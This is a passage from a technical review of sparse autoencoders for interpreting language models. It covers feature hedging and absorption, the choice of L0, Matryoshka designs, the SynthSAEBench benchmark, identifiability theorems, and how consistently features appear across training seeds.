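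|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 | f₁ plus some f₂, if the L1 penalty is weak |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.11 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

A short calculation accounts for the pattern. Suppose the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when f₁ is present. The squared error is then lowest when the decoder bias c equals the average activation without f₁, and c + d equals the average activation with f₁. Subtracting one from the other gives

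d = f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁ present) − P(f₂ | f₁ absent)] f₂

The bracket is 0 for independent features, 0.2 for the hierarchy, 0.1 for the positive correlation and −0.1 for the negative one. It has the same sign as φ, so any correlation pushes the latent away from f₁. In the independent case, the calculation also predicts that the bias contains f₂ with strength 0.2, which matches the trained bias.

A stronger L1 penalty reduced hedging only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, f₂ sometimes occurs alone, and a latent whose encoder has a component of f₂ may fire in response, which increases the penalty. Chanin and colleagues found that the latent was a blend at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but showed no hedging at 0.1. By the formula, the decoder should keep a small component of f₂ whatever the penalty, so "no hedging" probably means very little hedging. In the hierarchy, f₂ never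 occurs alone, so a component of f₂ in the encoder causes no extra firing. With anti-correlated features, the component is negative and can only make the latent fire less.

With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both features under either positive or negative correlation, even with the weak penalty. For the hierarchical pair, a second latent leads to absorption instead. Shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption therefore makes hedging worse.

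### The best single direction

In the hierarchical case we can find the best direction exactly, if we leave out the bias and let the encoder and decoder share one direction l of length one. Suppose f₁ occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both features occur on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. The latent's value is l·x and the reconstruction is (l·x)l, so the squared error on one input is ‖x‖² − (l·x)². Averaging over inputs gives

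E‖x‖² − lᵀMl, where M = E[xxᵀ]

M is called the second-moment matrix. In coordinates where f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), the inputs with f₁ alone contribute 0.3 to the top-left entry, and those with both features contribute 0.1 to every entry:

M = [0.4 0.1; 0.1 0.1]

The error is lowest when l is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, because this maximizes lᵀMl. If θ is the angle from f₁ towards f₂, then tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1 / (0.4 − 0.1), so θ is about 17 degrees. The average error is 0.070 in this direction, compared with 0.100 if the latent points exactly along f₁ and 0.150 along f₁ + f₂. Hedging therefore removes about 30% of the error that a correct latent, pointing along f₁, would leave.

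Chanin and colleagues computed the loss for the same probabilities along the path l ∝ (1 − α)f₁ + αf₂. The loss has a single minimum between f₁ (α = 0) and f₁ + f₂ (α = 0.5), and the eigenvector lies at α = 0.23. They also swapped the two probabilities, so that f₁ is usually accompanied by f₂. The eigenvector is then 40 degrees from f₁, almost an equal mixture of the two features, and the minimum again falls between f₁ and f₁ + f₂.

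They found that an L1 coefficient of 0.1 did not move the minimum. This is consistent with the calculation, in which the penalty moves the best angle by only about 0.2 degrees. The shift is small because the average value of the latent, 0.4 cos θ + 0.1 sin θ, hardly changes with θ near the minimum.

The eigenvector also matches the trained latent in the table. With the parent on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the eigenvector's child component is 0.24 times as large as its parent component, and the measured ratio was about a quarter. However, leaving out the bias would fail for independent features. They sometimes coincide by chance, which makes the off-diagonal entries of M positive and tilts the eigenvector unless a bias is included to remove the tilt.

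*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) reaches a similar answer for a latent that has to cover several features. As the features become very sparse, the best direction is the top eigenvector of a sum of matrices, one for each feature.

### The wrong number of active latents

An autoencoder with enough latents can still hedge if it is allowed to use too few of them at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with the five orthogonal features described earlier. On average two are present at a time, so the true L0 is 2. A BatchTopK autoencoder trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained another at 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents. They started it from the correct dictionary, so any change had to come from the loss rather than a bad starting point.

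The dictionary moved away from the correct solution. Four of the features were positively correlated with the fifth but not with each other, and each of their latents gained a positive component of the fifth feature and no component of the other three. Negative correlations produced negative components. This is the same effect as with a single latent. On some inputs, the sparsity constraint keeps the autoencoder from activating the fifth feature's latent, so the reconstruction is missing that feature. If it is missing more often when another latent fires, adding some of it to that latent's direction lowers the error.

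Negative correlations may matter more in practice because most concepts have nothing to do with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

A larger version has 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Autoencoders trained at an L0 of 11 again learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. At an L0 of 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many were still correct.

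Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an autoencoder by hand from the true directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88. The trained autoencoder's error at the same L0 was 2.73, or 44% lower, even though its directions were wrong. Inputs contain 11 features on average, so with only five active latents the correct dictionary omits about six features per input. The blended directions approximate those features using their correlations with the features that are represented.

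This undermines the usual way of comparing designs, which is to plot explained variance against L0 and prefer the higher curve. Below the true L0, the correct dictionary has the lower curve, so a training method that always found the true features would rank lower. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, although their directions bore little resemblance to the true features. The problem goes away at the true L0, but nobody knows what that is for a language model.

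It is safer to start training with L0 too high and lower it than to start too low and raise it. When L0 started at 20 and came down to 11, the autoencoder still learned the right features. When it started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong, apparently because the blends are a local minimum that training cannot easily leave. JumpReLU autoencoders needed less careful tuning, since a wide range of penalties left their L0 close to the true value.

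Correlation by itself does not prevent recovery in these models. With as many latents as features and the right L0, the autoencoders recovered correlated features, whether there were two, five or fifty. But these cases were easy in one respect, because all the feature directions were orthogonal and there were more dimensions than features.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained L1 autoencoders with 256 or 512 latents on a harder case, with 256 features in 64 dimensions, and varied how many features were children of others. None of the 200 main runs recovered the whole dictionary. Neither did any of 3,300 further runs with a faster training procedure, though some of those had too few latents to succeed. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in the main runs, but on average at most 4% of the true features had their own latent with a cosine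 similarity of at least 0.95.

The results were about as bad when all the features were independent, so correlation was not the main obstacle. The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, so none of the penalties in those runs came close to the right L0. Plascencia's results are consistent with the smaller experiments, but they show that having enough latents is not sufficient, and that a plain L1 penalty may never reach the right L0 when the features overlap.

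### Evidence from language models

In a language model, we cannot compare latents with the true features, so Chanin and colleagues looked for a side effect of hedging. If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should remove that part from the first latent. They took a trained autoencoder and continued training two copies on the same text, one with 64 new latents added. For each original latent, they computed the difference between its decoder directions in the two copies and measured how much of that difference lay in the space spanned by the decoder directions of the 64 new latents. They subtracted the same quantity for 64 random directions and called the average over all original latents the hedging degree.

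In dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell as width increased. It was much higher in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536. BatchTopK autoencoders had more hedging than L1 ones, which fits the toy-model result that an L1 penalty discourages blends of positively correlated features.

In one of their examples, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use. Since "rel" also appears in other kinds of link, the two concepts are related roughly as parent and child.

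The trend with width is convincing, but the absolute numbers are harder to interpret. The hedging degree rises with the number of latents added, up to about 250. It may also include changes other than hedging, such as a latent for a combination of features splitting into separate latents once there is room for them. It probably misses much of the mixing due to a low L0, because adding latents to a BatchTopK autoencoder does not let more of them fire at once. That could be why L0 had only a small effect on the measure.

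Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a different side effect to look for the right L0 in a language model. If latents are clean, most decoder directions should have a dot product near zero with any given activation, because most features are absent. Blended directions have larger dot products because they contain parts of many features. One can therefore rank the dot products and check a value near the middle. In the 50-feature model, this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions was also lowest there, so hedging on correlated features made the directions less orthogonal in this model.

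For BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the value was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250. Performance on more than 100 tasks that involve predicting a concept from a few latents peaked at roughly the same L0. Results for layer 5 of the same model and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B pointed to an L0 of about 200. Most public autoencoders with a listed L0 have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most researchers use autoencoders that are too sparse.

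Two different indicators agree, which is a good reason to take this seriously, though both are indirect. There may also be no single right L0. Some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed, as if the value were too low for some and too high for others.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka autoencoders, the design that reduced absorption on GPT-2 small, nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used 65,536 latents, with inner dictionaries made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of these four dictionaries and the full one. Latents in the smallest dictionary contribute to every reconstruction, so they tend to learn general features, and the later ones can specialise.

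In the absorption example, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. If the inner dictionary has a single latent that represents the parent and fires whenever the parent is present, the inner error is 0.05, all from the missing child. If that latent does not fire when the child is present, as in absorption, the inner reconstruction misses both features on those inputs and the error doubles to 0.10. The inner loss therefore discourages absorption. But the lowest error with one latent, 0.038, comes from a blend tilted 13 degrees from the parent towards the child, so the inner dictionary hedges as other narrow autoencoders do.

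On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE usually needed only one latent per letter, while BatchTopK spread the information over three. However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and training took about 50% longer. The reduction in absorption is large relative to these drawbacks, but the first-letter task does not test for hedging.

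Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging against absorption by giving each inner dictionary's loss its own weight. Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one, so the right weight can make them cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. When the children were present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left some absorption of the rarest child and some hedging on the most common one.

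On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues set each dictionary's loss weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger dictionary's. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than either the standard Matryoshka loss or an ordinary autoencoder on feature splitting, predicting concepts from single latents, and targeted probe perturbation, which removes the latents for one concept and checks whether detectors for other concepts still work. Scores on a related test, spurious correlation removal, were best at higher multiples, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why.

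Much of the evidence that Matryoshka latents are better separated also came from the two removal tests, which now look unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that when the tests removed 500 latents, scores on both fell as an autoencoder trained, which would imply that training made it worse. On synthetic data, spurious correlation removal scores were negatively correlated with true quality when the test removed many latents. The absorption results don't depend on these tests, but any claim that Matryoshka latents can be changed separately needs better evidence.

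### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, combines these problems at a more realistic size. It has 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 hierarchies, and it also includes random correlations. On average, 34 features are present at once. The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that dictionaries for language models are also always too narrow.

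No autoencoder design fully recovered the features. The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. It combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best F1 score, about 0.88, but poor explained variance. Matching pursuit had the highest explained variance but scored poorly on detection and on how closely its latents' directions matched the features' directions. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the information needed to detect the features was available.

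Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of the random correlations. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, where more latents had stopped firing, and slightly lowered F1. Hedging would produce this pattern, but the effect was small. They suspect that hierarchy and overlapping directions matter more in this benchmark, and Plascencia's results also fit that explanation.

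*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran its own autoencoders on the benchmark and found the same gap between reconstruction and recovery. A BatchTopK autoencoder with 20 active latents explained 80% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents was only 0.32. In these runs, Matryoshka had the worst recovery (0.31) and TopK the best (0.64). The ranking of designs evidently depends on the training setup and the recovery measure, so the Matryoshka result above is less secure than the general finding that good reconstruction doesn't imply good features.

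*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a follow-up post, describes how an AI agent searched for better designs and raised the F1 score for detection from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the probes. The average cosine similarity between latents and their matching features rose much less, from 0.78 to 0.84. The improvements may be specific to this benchmark, and early attempts to transfer them to language models gave mixed results.

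An experiment in the discussion under the post suggests why. A decoder with 4,096 latents received the true feature strengths, which ruled out encoder errors, but the average cosine similarity still reached only about 0.87, or an angle of about 30 degrees. The other 12,288 features have no latents, so the decoder reduces its error by mixing parts of them into the directions it has. A latent can therefore fire on almost exactly the right inputs and still point partly towards other features.

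## What has been proved about recovering the underlying features?

The underlying features of a language model aren't known, but if a theorem showed that only one dictionary fits the data, any autoencoder that fit well enough would have found it. Several such theorems exist, and most don't assume that features are independent. They instead require features to occur in enough different combinations, which is weaker than independence in some ways and stronger in others. They also require conditions that trained autoencoders don't meet or that nobody can check. In practice, two autoencoders trained on the same data usually learn partly different dictionaries.

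### Identifiability

A dictionary is identifiable if no other dictionary is consistent with the data, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the latents or doubling a direction's length while halving its coefficients. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) uses the term "essentially unique" for a decomposition that has only these trivial alternatives.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, distinguish whether the data determine the dictionary from whether each activation has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known. Even if every training run produces the same dictionary, an activation may have more than one sparse code. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that for some dictionaries, for every encoder there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates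 different latents on some inputs.

Even a simple dictionary can have ambiguous codes. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, which might stand for "red", "square" and "red square". The activation (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2d₃. Both codes have two active latents, so an L0 penalty does not favor either one.

### When a known dictionary gives unique codes

Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active latents, produce the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the decoder maps it to zero, so some set of at most 2k decoder directions is linearly dependent. The dictionary's spark is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation can have two such codes.

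Computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes, but the coherence μ gives a lower bound. Take any s directions of length one and write down the matrix of their dot products. It has ones on the diagonal and entries no larger than μ elsewhere. If (s − 1)μ is less than 1, each diagonal entry is larger than the rest of its row combined, which makes the matrix invertible and the directions linearly independent. A dependent set must therefore contain at least 1 + 1/μ directions, so codes are unique whenever

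k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

People use this classical theorem well beyond neural networks. *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data*, for example, applies Elad's version to the search for small sets of genes that predict whether a cancer will spread. The theorem does not involve how often latents fire together, so it neither assumes nor implies that they are independent.

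For realistic dictionaries, the guarantee covers far fewer active latents than the dozens typically active at once in a trained autoencoder. It covers up to five at a coherence of 0.11, four once the coherence passes 1/9, and only one at 0.35. If these coherence figures are average nearest-neighbour cosines, the true guarantee may cover even fewer, because coherence depends on the single closest pair.

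Spreading the directions out better would not solve this. For a dictionary the size of Levinson's, the Welch bound puts the lowest possible coherence at about 0.027. Even a dictionary that reached this bound would guarantee uniqueness only up to 18 active latents, and Levinson's has 64.

However, the coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it is no evidence that recovery fails. It also covers the worst case, so one close pair lowers the guarantee for the whole dictionary, including combinations that leave the pair out. For the earlier pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the condition guarantees uniqueness for only one active latent, although both can be read out exactly. With directions drawn at random in 768 dimensions, every set of 768 is linearly independent with probability one, so the spark is 769 and exact codes are unique up to 384 active latents.

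The spark has the opposite weakness. It gives no protection against error, since a set of directions can be technically independent but so close to dependent that a tiny change in the activation changes the code completely. The usual remedy is the restricted isometry property, which requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, with δ well below 1. Different sparse codes then give clearly different activations. Random dictionaries very probably have this property if the number of dimensions is around k log(n/k), up to a constant. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put this at about 920 dimensions, which many language models exceed. A purely linear readout would need about 20,000. But a trained dictionary is not random, and checking the property for every combination of latents is impossible at this size.

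### When the data determine the dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied the harder problem, in which the dictionary is unknown. They assumed that every activation is an exact sum of at most k true directions and that the true dictionary has a spark above 2k. They proved that, given enough suitably varied activations, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs each one with k active latents must match the true dictionary up to the order and scale of its directions.

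The argument is easiest to follow for k = 2. Activations that contain features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that contain features 1 and 3 lie in another. An alternative dictionary has a finite number of pairs of latents, so with enough activations from the first plane, it must use the same pair for at least two of them. That pair then spans the same plane. The same is true of the second plane, and the two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. If feature 1 only occurred with feature 2, there would be only one plane, and the direction of feature 1 within it would be undetermined.

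So the features don't need to be independent. The combinations can have any relative frequencies, provided each occurs often enough. Independent features will eventually produce every combination, but so will many correlated ones. Features in a strict hierarchy will not, because no input contains "golden retriever" without "dog".

One version of the theorem requires k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k features. For 10 features and k = 2, this means 3 × 45 = 135 activations. For 20,480 features and k = 64, it means more than 10¹⁸⁸. These numbers are also sufficient rather than necessary, but no body of text contains every set of 64 features, so the theorem cannot be applied directly to a language model.

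### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

Recent work replaces the "every combination" requirement with conditions that real data might meet. None of the theorems below shows that sparsity makes the latents independent. If recovery succeeds, the latents have the same dependence as the underlying features.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved identifiability without a probabilistic model of the features. They assume that each activation contains only a few features, that the features are reasonably strong when present, and that their directions are nearly orthogonal. They also assume that, for any two features i and j, the fraction of i's occurrences in which j is also present is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

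If two features are independent, this fraction is the overall frequency of j. With 16,384 features, as in SynthSAEBench, the limit of 1/√n is about 0.8%, so a feature present on 5% of inputs would break the condition even if it were independent of every other feature. Two mutually exclusive features would satisfy the condition, so independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A child feature always breaks it, because the parent is present whenever the child is. The limit also seems to matter in practice. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that recovery fell sharply as the fraction approached the limit of 1/16.

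Their theorem allows feature splitting. An alternative dictionary may divide one feature among several latents, as long as some weighted sum of them points in nearly the same direction as the feature.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a modified training procedure finds the features, a stronger kind of result than showing that the right answer is unique. The proof draws the feature directions at random and makes the autoencoder's output so small that latents learn without affecting each other. It also needs a very large dictionary, with roughly n(1/p)ˢ latents if s equally strong features are present at a time and each latent fires on a fraction p of inputs. For n = 256 features, s = 3 and p = 0.01, that is 256 million latents, while their simulation of this case used 2,048. The proof also leaves out a useful interaction between latents. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned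 a feature, that feature largely disappears from the reconstruction error, so training pushes other latents less strongly to learn it again.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does assume that all features are independent and identically distributed, with each absent with probability S. The autoencoder has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its encoder is the transpose of its decoder. Even so, the paper proves full recovery only as S approaches 1.

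In one of their examples, the encoder fails to recover the features' strengths. Three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two nearly cancel. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature is the strongest, but its output is lower than the first's, and the third feature's output is zero even though it is active.

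In the limit, almost every activation that contains any feature contains exactly one, so there is no interference from other features to cancel. This requires much more than each feature being rare. In SynthSAEBench, a feature is absent from 99.8% of inputs on average, but an input still contains 34 features. The same encoder would work perfectly if the features were mutually exclusive, which is a strong form of dependence. The theorem relies on features not occurring together, and independence only makes the calculation easier.

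The theorem also requires every pair of feature directions to have a dot product of zero or less. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy this, so in 768 dimensions the result covers at most 1,536 features. This allows some superposition, but far less than people usually think language models have.

The conditions in Nelson and colleagues' theorem come closest to ones that could be checked on a trained autoencoder. Under them, two autoencoders with low reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign. The restricted isometry property has to hold only for latents that fire on either of two inputs drawn from the data, not for every possible combination of latents. The active latents' strengths must also vary enough to fill out a region of space.

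The proof requires that, for any latents i and j, two random inputs have some chance of sharing only latent i, and some chance of sharing no latents while one contains i and the other contains j. This is a statistical form of the earlier intersecting-planes argument. Correlated or mutually exclusive latents can meet both conditions, so independence is not required. A latent that fires only when its parent does cannot meet them, because any two inputs that share the child also share the parent.

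### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

Hierarchies are a problem for most of these theorems, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains why they are also a problem for the L1 loss. Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose and asks what must be true of any dictionary that small changes cannot improve. The analysis assumes that each input gets its best possible code, so it ignores the encoder's limitations.

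For two latents, the condition restricts the angle θ between their directions. Subtracting latent 2's average activation from its activations and then dividing by that average turns "off" into −1. On inputs where latent 1 is off, −cos θ must lie within the range of latent 2's rescaled values.

This condition is easy to satisfy if the latents fire independently and rarely. Suppose latent 2 has an average of 0.1 and reaches 1 on some inputs where latent 1 is off. The range then runs from −1 to 9, which includes −cos θ for every possible angle. But the condition does not require independence. Two strongly correlated latents also satisfy it if each still sometimes takes its extreme values when the other is off.

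If latent 1 is a parent and latent 2 is its child, the child is off whenever the parent is off, and the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so both latents must have the same direction. A dictionary is therefore never optimal under this loss if its parent and child latents have separate directions and each fires exactly when its feature is present. Absorption is one way for training to lower the loss from such a dictionary.

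### The encoder gap

The theorems about unique codes assume that some procedure finds the code. A one-step encoder often misses it. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap, because the encoder learns one mapping in advance and applies it to every input instead of searching for each input's code separately.

The shortcut depends on which features occurred together during training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained autoencoders on some combinations of features and found that they did poorly on new combinations of the same features. A separate search for each activation, using the true dictionary, recovered the features almost perfectly, so the activations contained enough information.

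When Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the same search with the autoencoder's own dictionary, the gap remained because many of the learned directions were wrong. The encoder alone therefore doesn't explain the gap.

Results from Nelson and colleagues suggest that a better search for the active latents helps much only when the dictionary is good. They generated data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time and both positive and negative coefficients. They trained pairs of autoencoders and measured the overlap between their codes, which is the number of matched latents active in both divided by the number active in either. For TopK, which allows only positive values, the matched directions had an average cosine of 0.61, and the overlap was 0.11 with the autoencoders' own encoders and 0.17 with a separate search. For a version that also allows negative values, the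 average cosine was 0.94, and the overlap was 0.49 with its own encoder and 0.91 with the search. Adding an encoder that refines its code over five steps, along with a penalty that improves the dictionary, raised the overlap to 0.997.

This success did not carry over to the language model Pythia-160M, where the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs but an overlap of only 0.38, slightly below TopK's 0.40. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, because training ends up at different solutions even though the encoder could represent better ones.

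### Training again with a different seed

Retraining with a different random seed is the most direct test available on a real model. If the data and the loss determined the dictionary, and training always found the best solution, changing the seed would only reorder the latents. If the dictionaries differ in more than order, at least one of them is not the unique answer. Matching dictionaries would not prove that the latents were correct, since every run might learn the same absorbed or hedged directions.

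Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of separately trained autoencoders to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only about 30% of latents were shared for autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for those with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. Wider dictionaries and more active latents lowered the shared fraction, while longer training raised it. Many of the unshared latents had clear interpretations, so a latent being easy to interpret doesn't mean it will reappear in another run.

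The 0.7 threshold is quite lenient, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. In the simple absorption example, the absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both the parent and the child, so on direction alone it would count as a match for either.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, though most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. That average is much higher than 30%, but they compared only decoder directions and used a smaller model and dictionary.

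The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them harmed reconstruction much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them. Together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same subspace in every run, which training apparently divided up differently each time. This would be expected if the data determined a plane but contained too few combinations to determine the lines within it, although Gerasimov and colleagues did not test that explanation directly on language-model data.

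Whether two runs share a latent also depends on how much that latent affects the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 TopK latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

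They traced this to a few extremely large activation values, which put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent along (1, 0) can reconstruct it with strength 10. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 8.33, work equally well, as do many other pairs. TopK doesn't favor any of these solutions as long as enough latents are available, but an L1 penalty favors the single latent because the pair's strengths add up to 16.7 instead of 10.

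The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run.

| Model | Variance along the main direction | TopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 32 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 61 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90 | 75 | 95 |

Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the figure from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. Removing the main direction before training also raised it, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But across the whole dictionary, the share of latents that reappeared stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important latents were so unstable, but they don't explain most of the disagreement across the dictionary.

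### Atomic features

A more optimistic reading is that one true dictionary exists and trained autoencoders find different parts of it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K "atomic" directions, or atoms, which satisfy one side of the restricted isometry property. It proves that if the atoms occur in every combination of K, with sufficiently varied strengths, any smaller dictionary that also reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least 2K latents for some activations.

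Their second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to include every atom and whose error is only nearly the lowest possible. It replaces independence with the much weaker condition that whenever one atom is present, every other atom has at least some fixed probability of being absent. Two atoms may therefore be strongly correlated. Such a dictionary, with m latents, will recover every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common.

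This theorem may guarantee recovery of only a small fraction of the atoms. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the combined frequency of all atoms after the first m is roughly proportional to 1/m. Even if the constant is 1, the theorem then covers only about the √m most common atoms, or 64 for a dictionary of 4,096. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that many more atoms could be recovered.

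They tested the theory on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. These results are good evidence for a stable core, and they are consistent with the findings on random seeds, which also show a stable group alongside many latents that change from seed to seed. They don't show that the persistent directions are the atoms themselves.

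The theory makes a more surprising prediction about hierarchies. A third theorem says that large enough dictionaries recover when both parents and children are present, though not necessarily their exact directions. For a parent with direction a and strength z, and a child with direction b and strength w,

za + wb = (z + λw)a + w(b − λa)

for any λ ≥ 0. Both versions have the same latents firing on the same inputs, so the data cannot tell b from b − λa. This may seem to conflict with Dorrell's result, but the losses differ. Peng and colleagues allow up to K active latents at no cost, so silencing the parent saves nothing, whereas an L1 penalty rewards it.

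In one test, recovery of the feature "starts with a" got worse as the dictionary grew, because latents for longer prefixes such as "ab" and "ap" fired instead on some of its cases. Recovery then improved in the largest dictionaries, which also had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same number of active latents, the decline disappeared, so the feature had apparently been lost because too few latents could fire at once.

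## Do the latents of language-model autoencoders fire independently?

Latents do not fire independently. Clarke reported in the 2024 talk that they fire together more often than expected by chance, even in large autoencoders, and later studies of other models and designs have also found groups of dependent latents. The amount of dependence is harder to determine, partly because the most dependent pairs differ from one measure to another.

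### Counting coincidences

The number of times two latents are expected to fire together by chance shrinks quickly as dictionaries grow. The post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* uses autoencoders for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents, all with an L0 of around 40. In the smallest, two typical latents would fire together by chance about 2,700 times in a million tokens. In the largest, they would do so about once in six million tokens. If two latents in the largest autoencoder fired together once in a million tokens, that would be six times the chance rate, and if they never did, that would be no evidence that they exclude each other.

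Estimates of conditional probabilities are also unreliable for rare latents, so *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) drops any latent that fires on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples. For a latent that fires on exactly 20, an estimate of 50% still has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

The choice of measure matters too. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) uses the Jaccard index, the number of places where both latents fire divided by the number where at least one does. The table compares this index with three other measures for made-up pairs of latents.

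| Pair | Ratio to chance | Jaccard index | φ | Larger conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each on 50% of tokens | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 50% |
| Each on 0.1% of tokens, together on 0.01% | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Parent on 10%, child on 0.1% and always with the parent | 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 100% |

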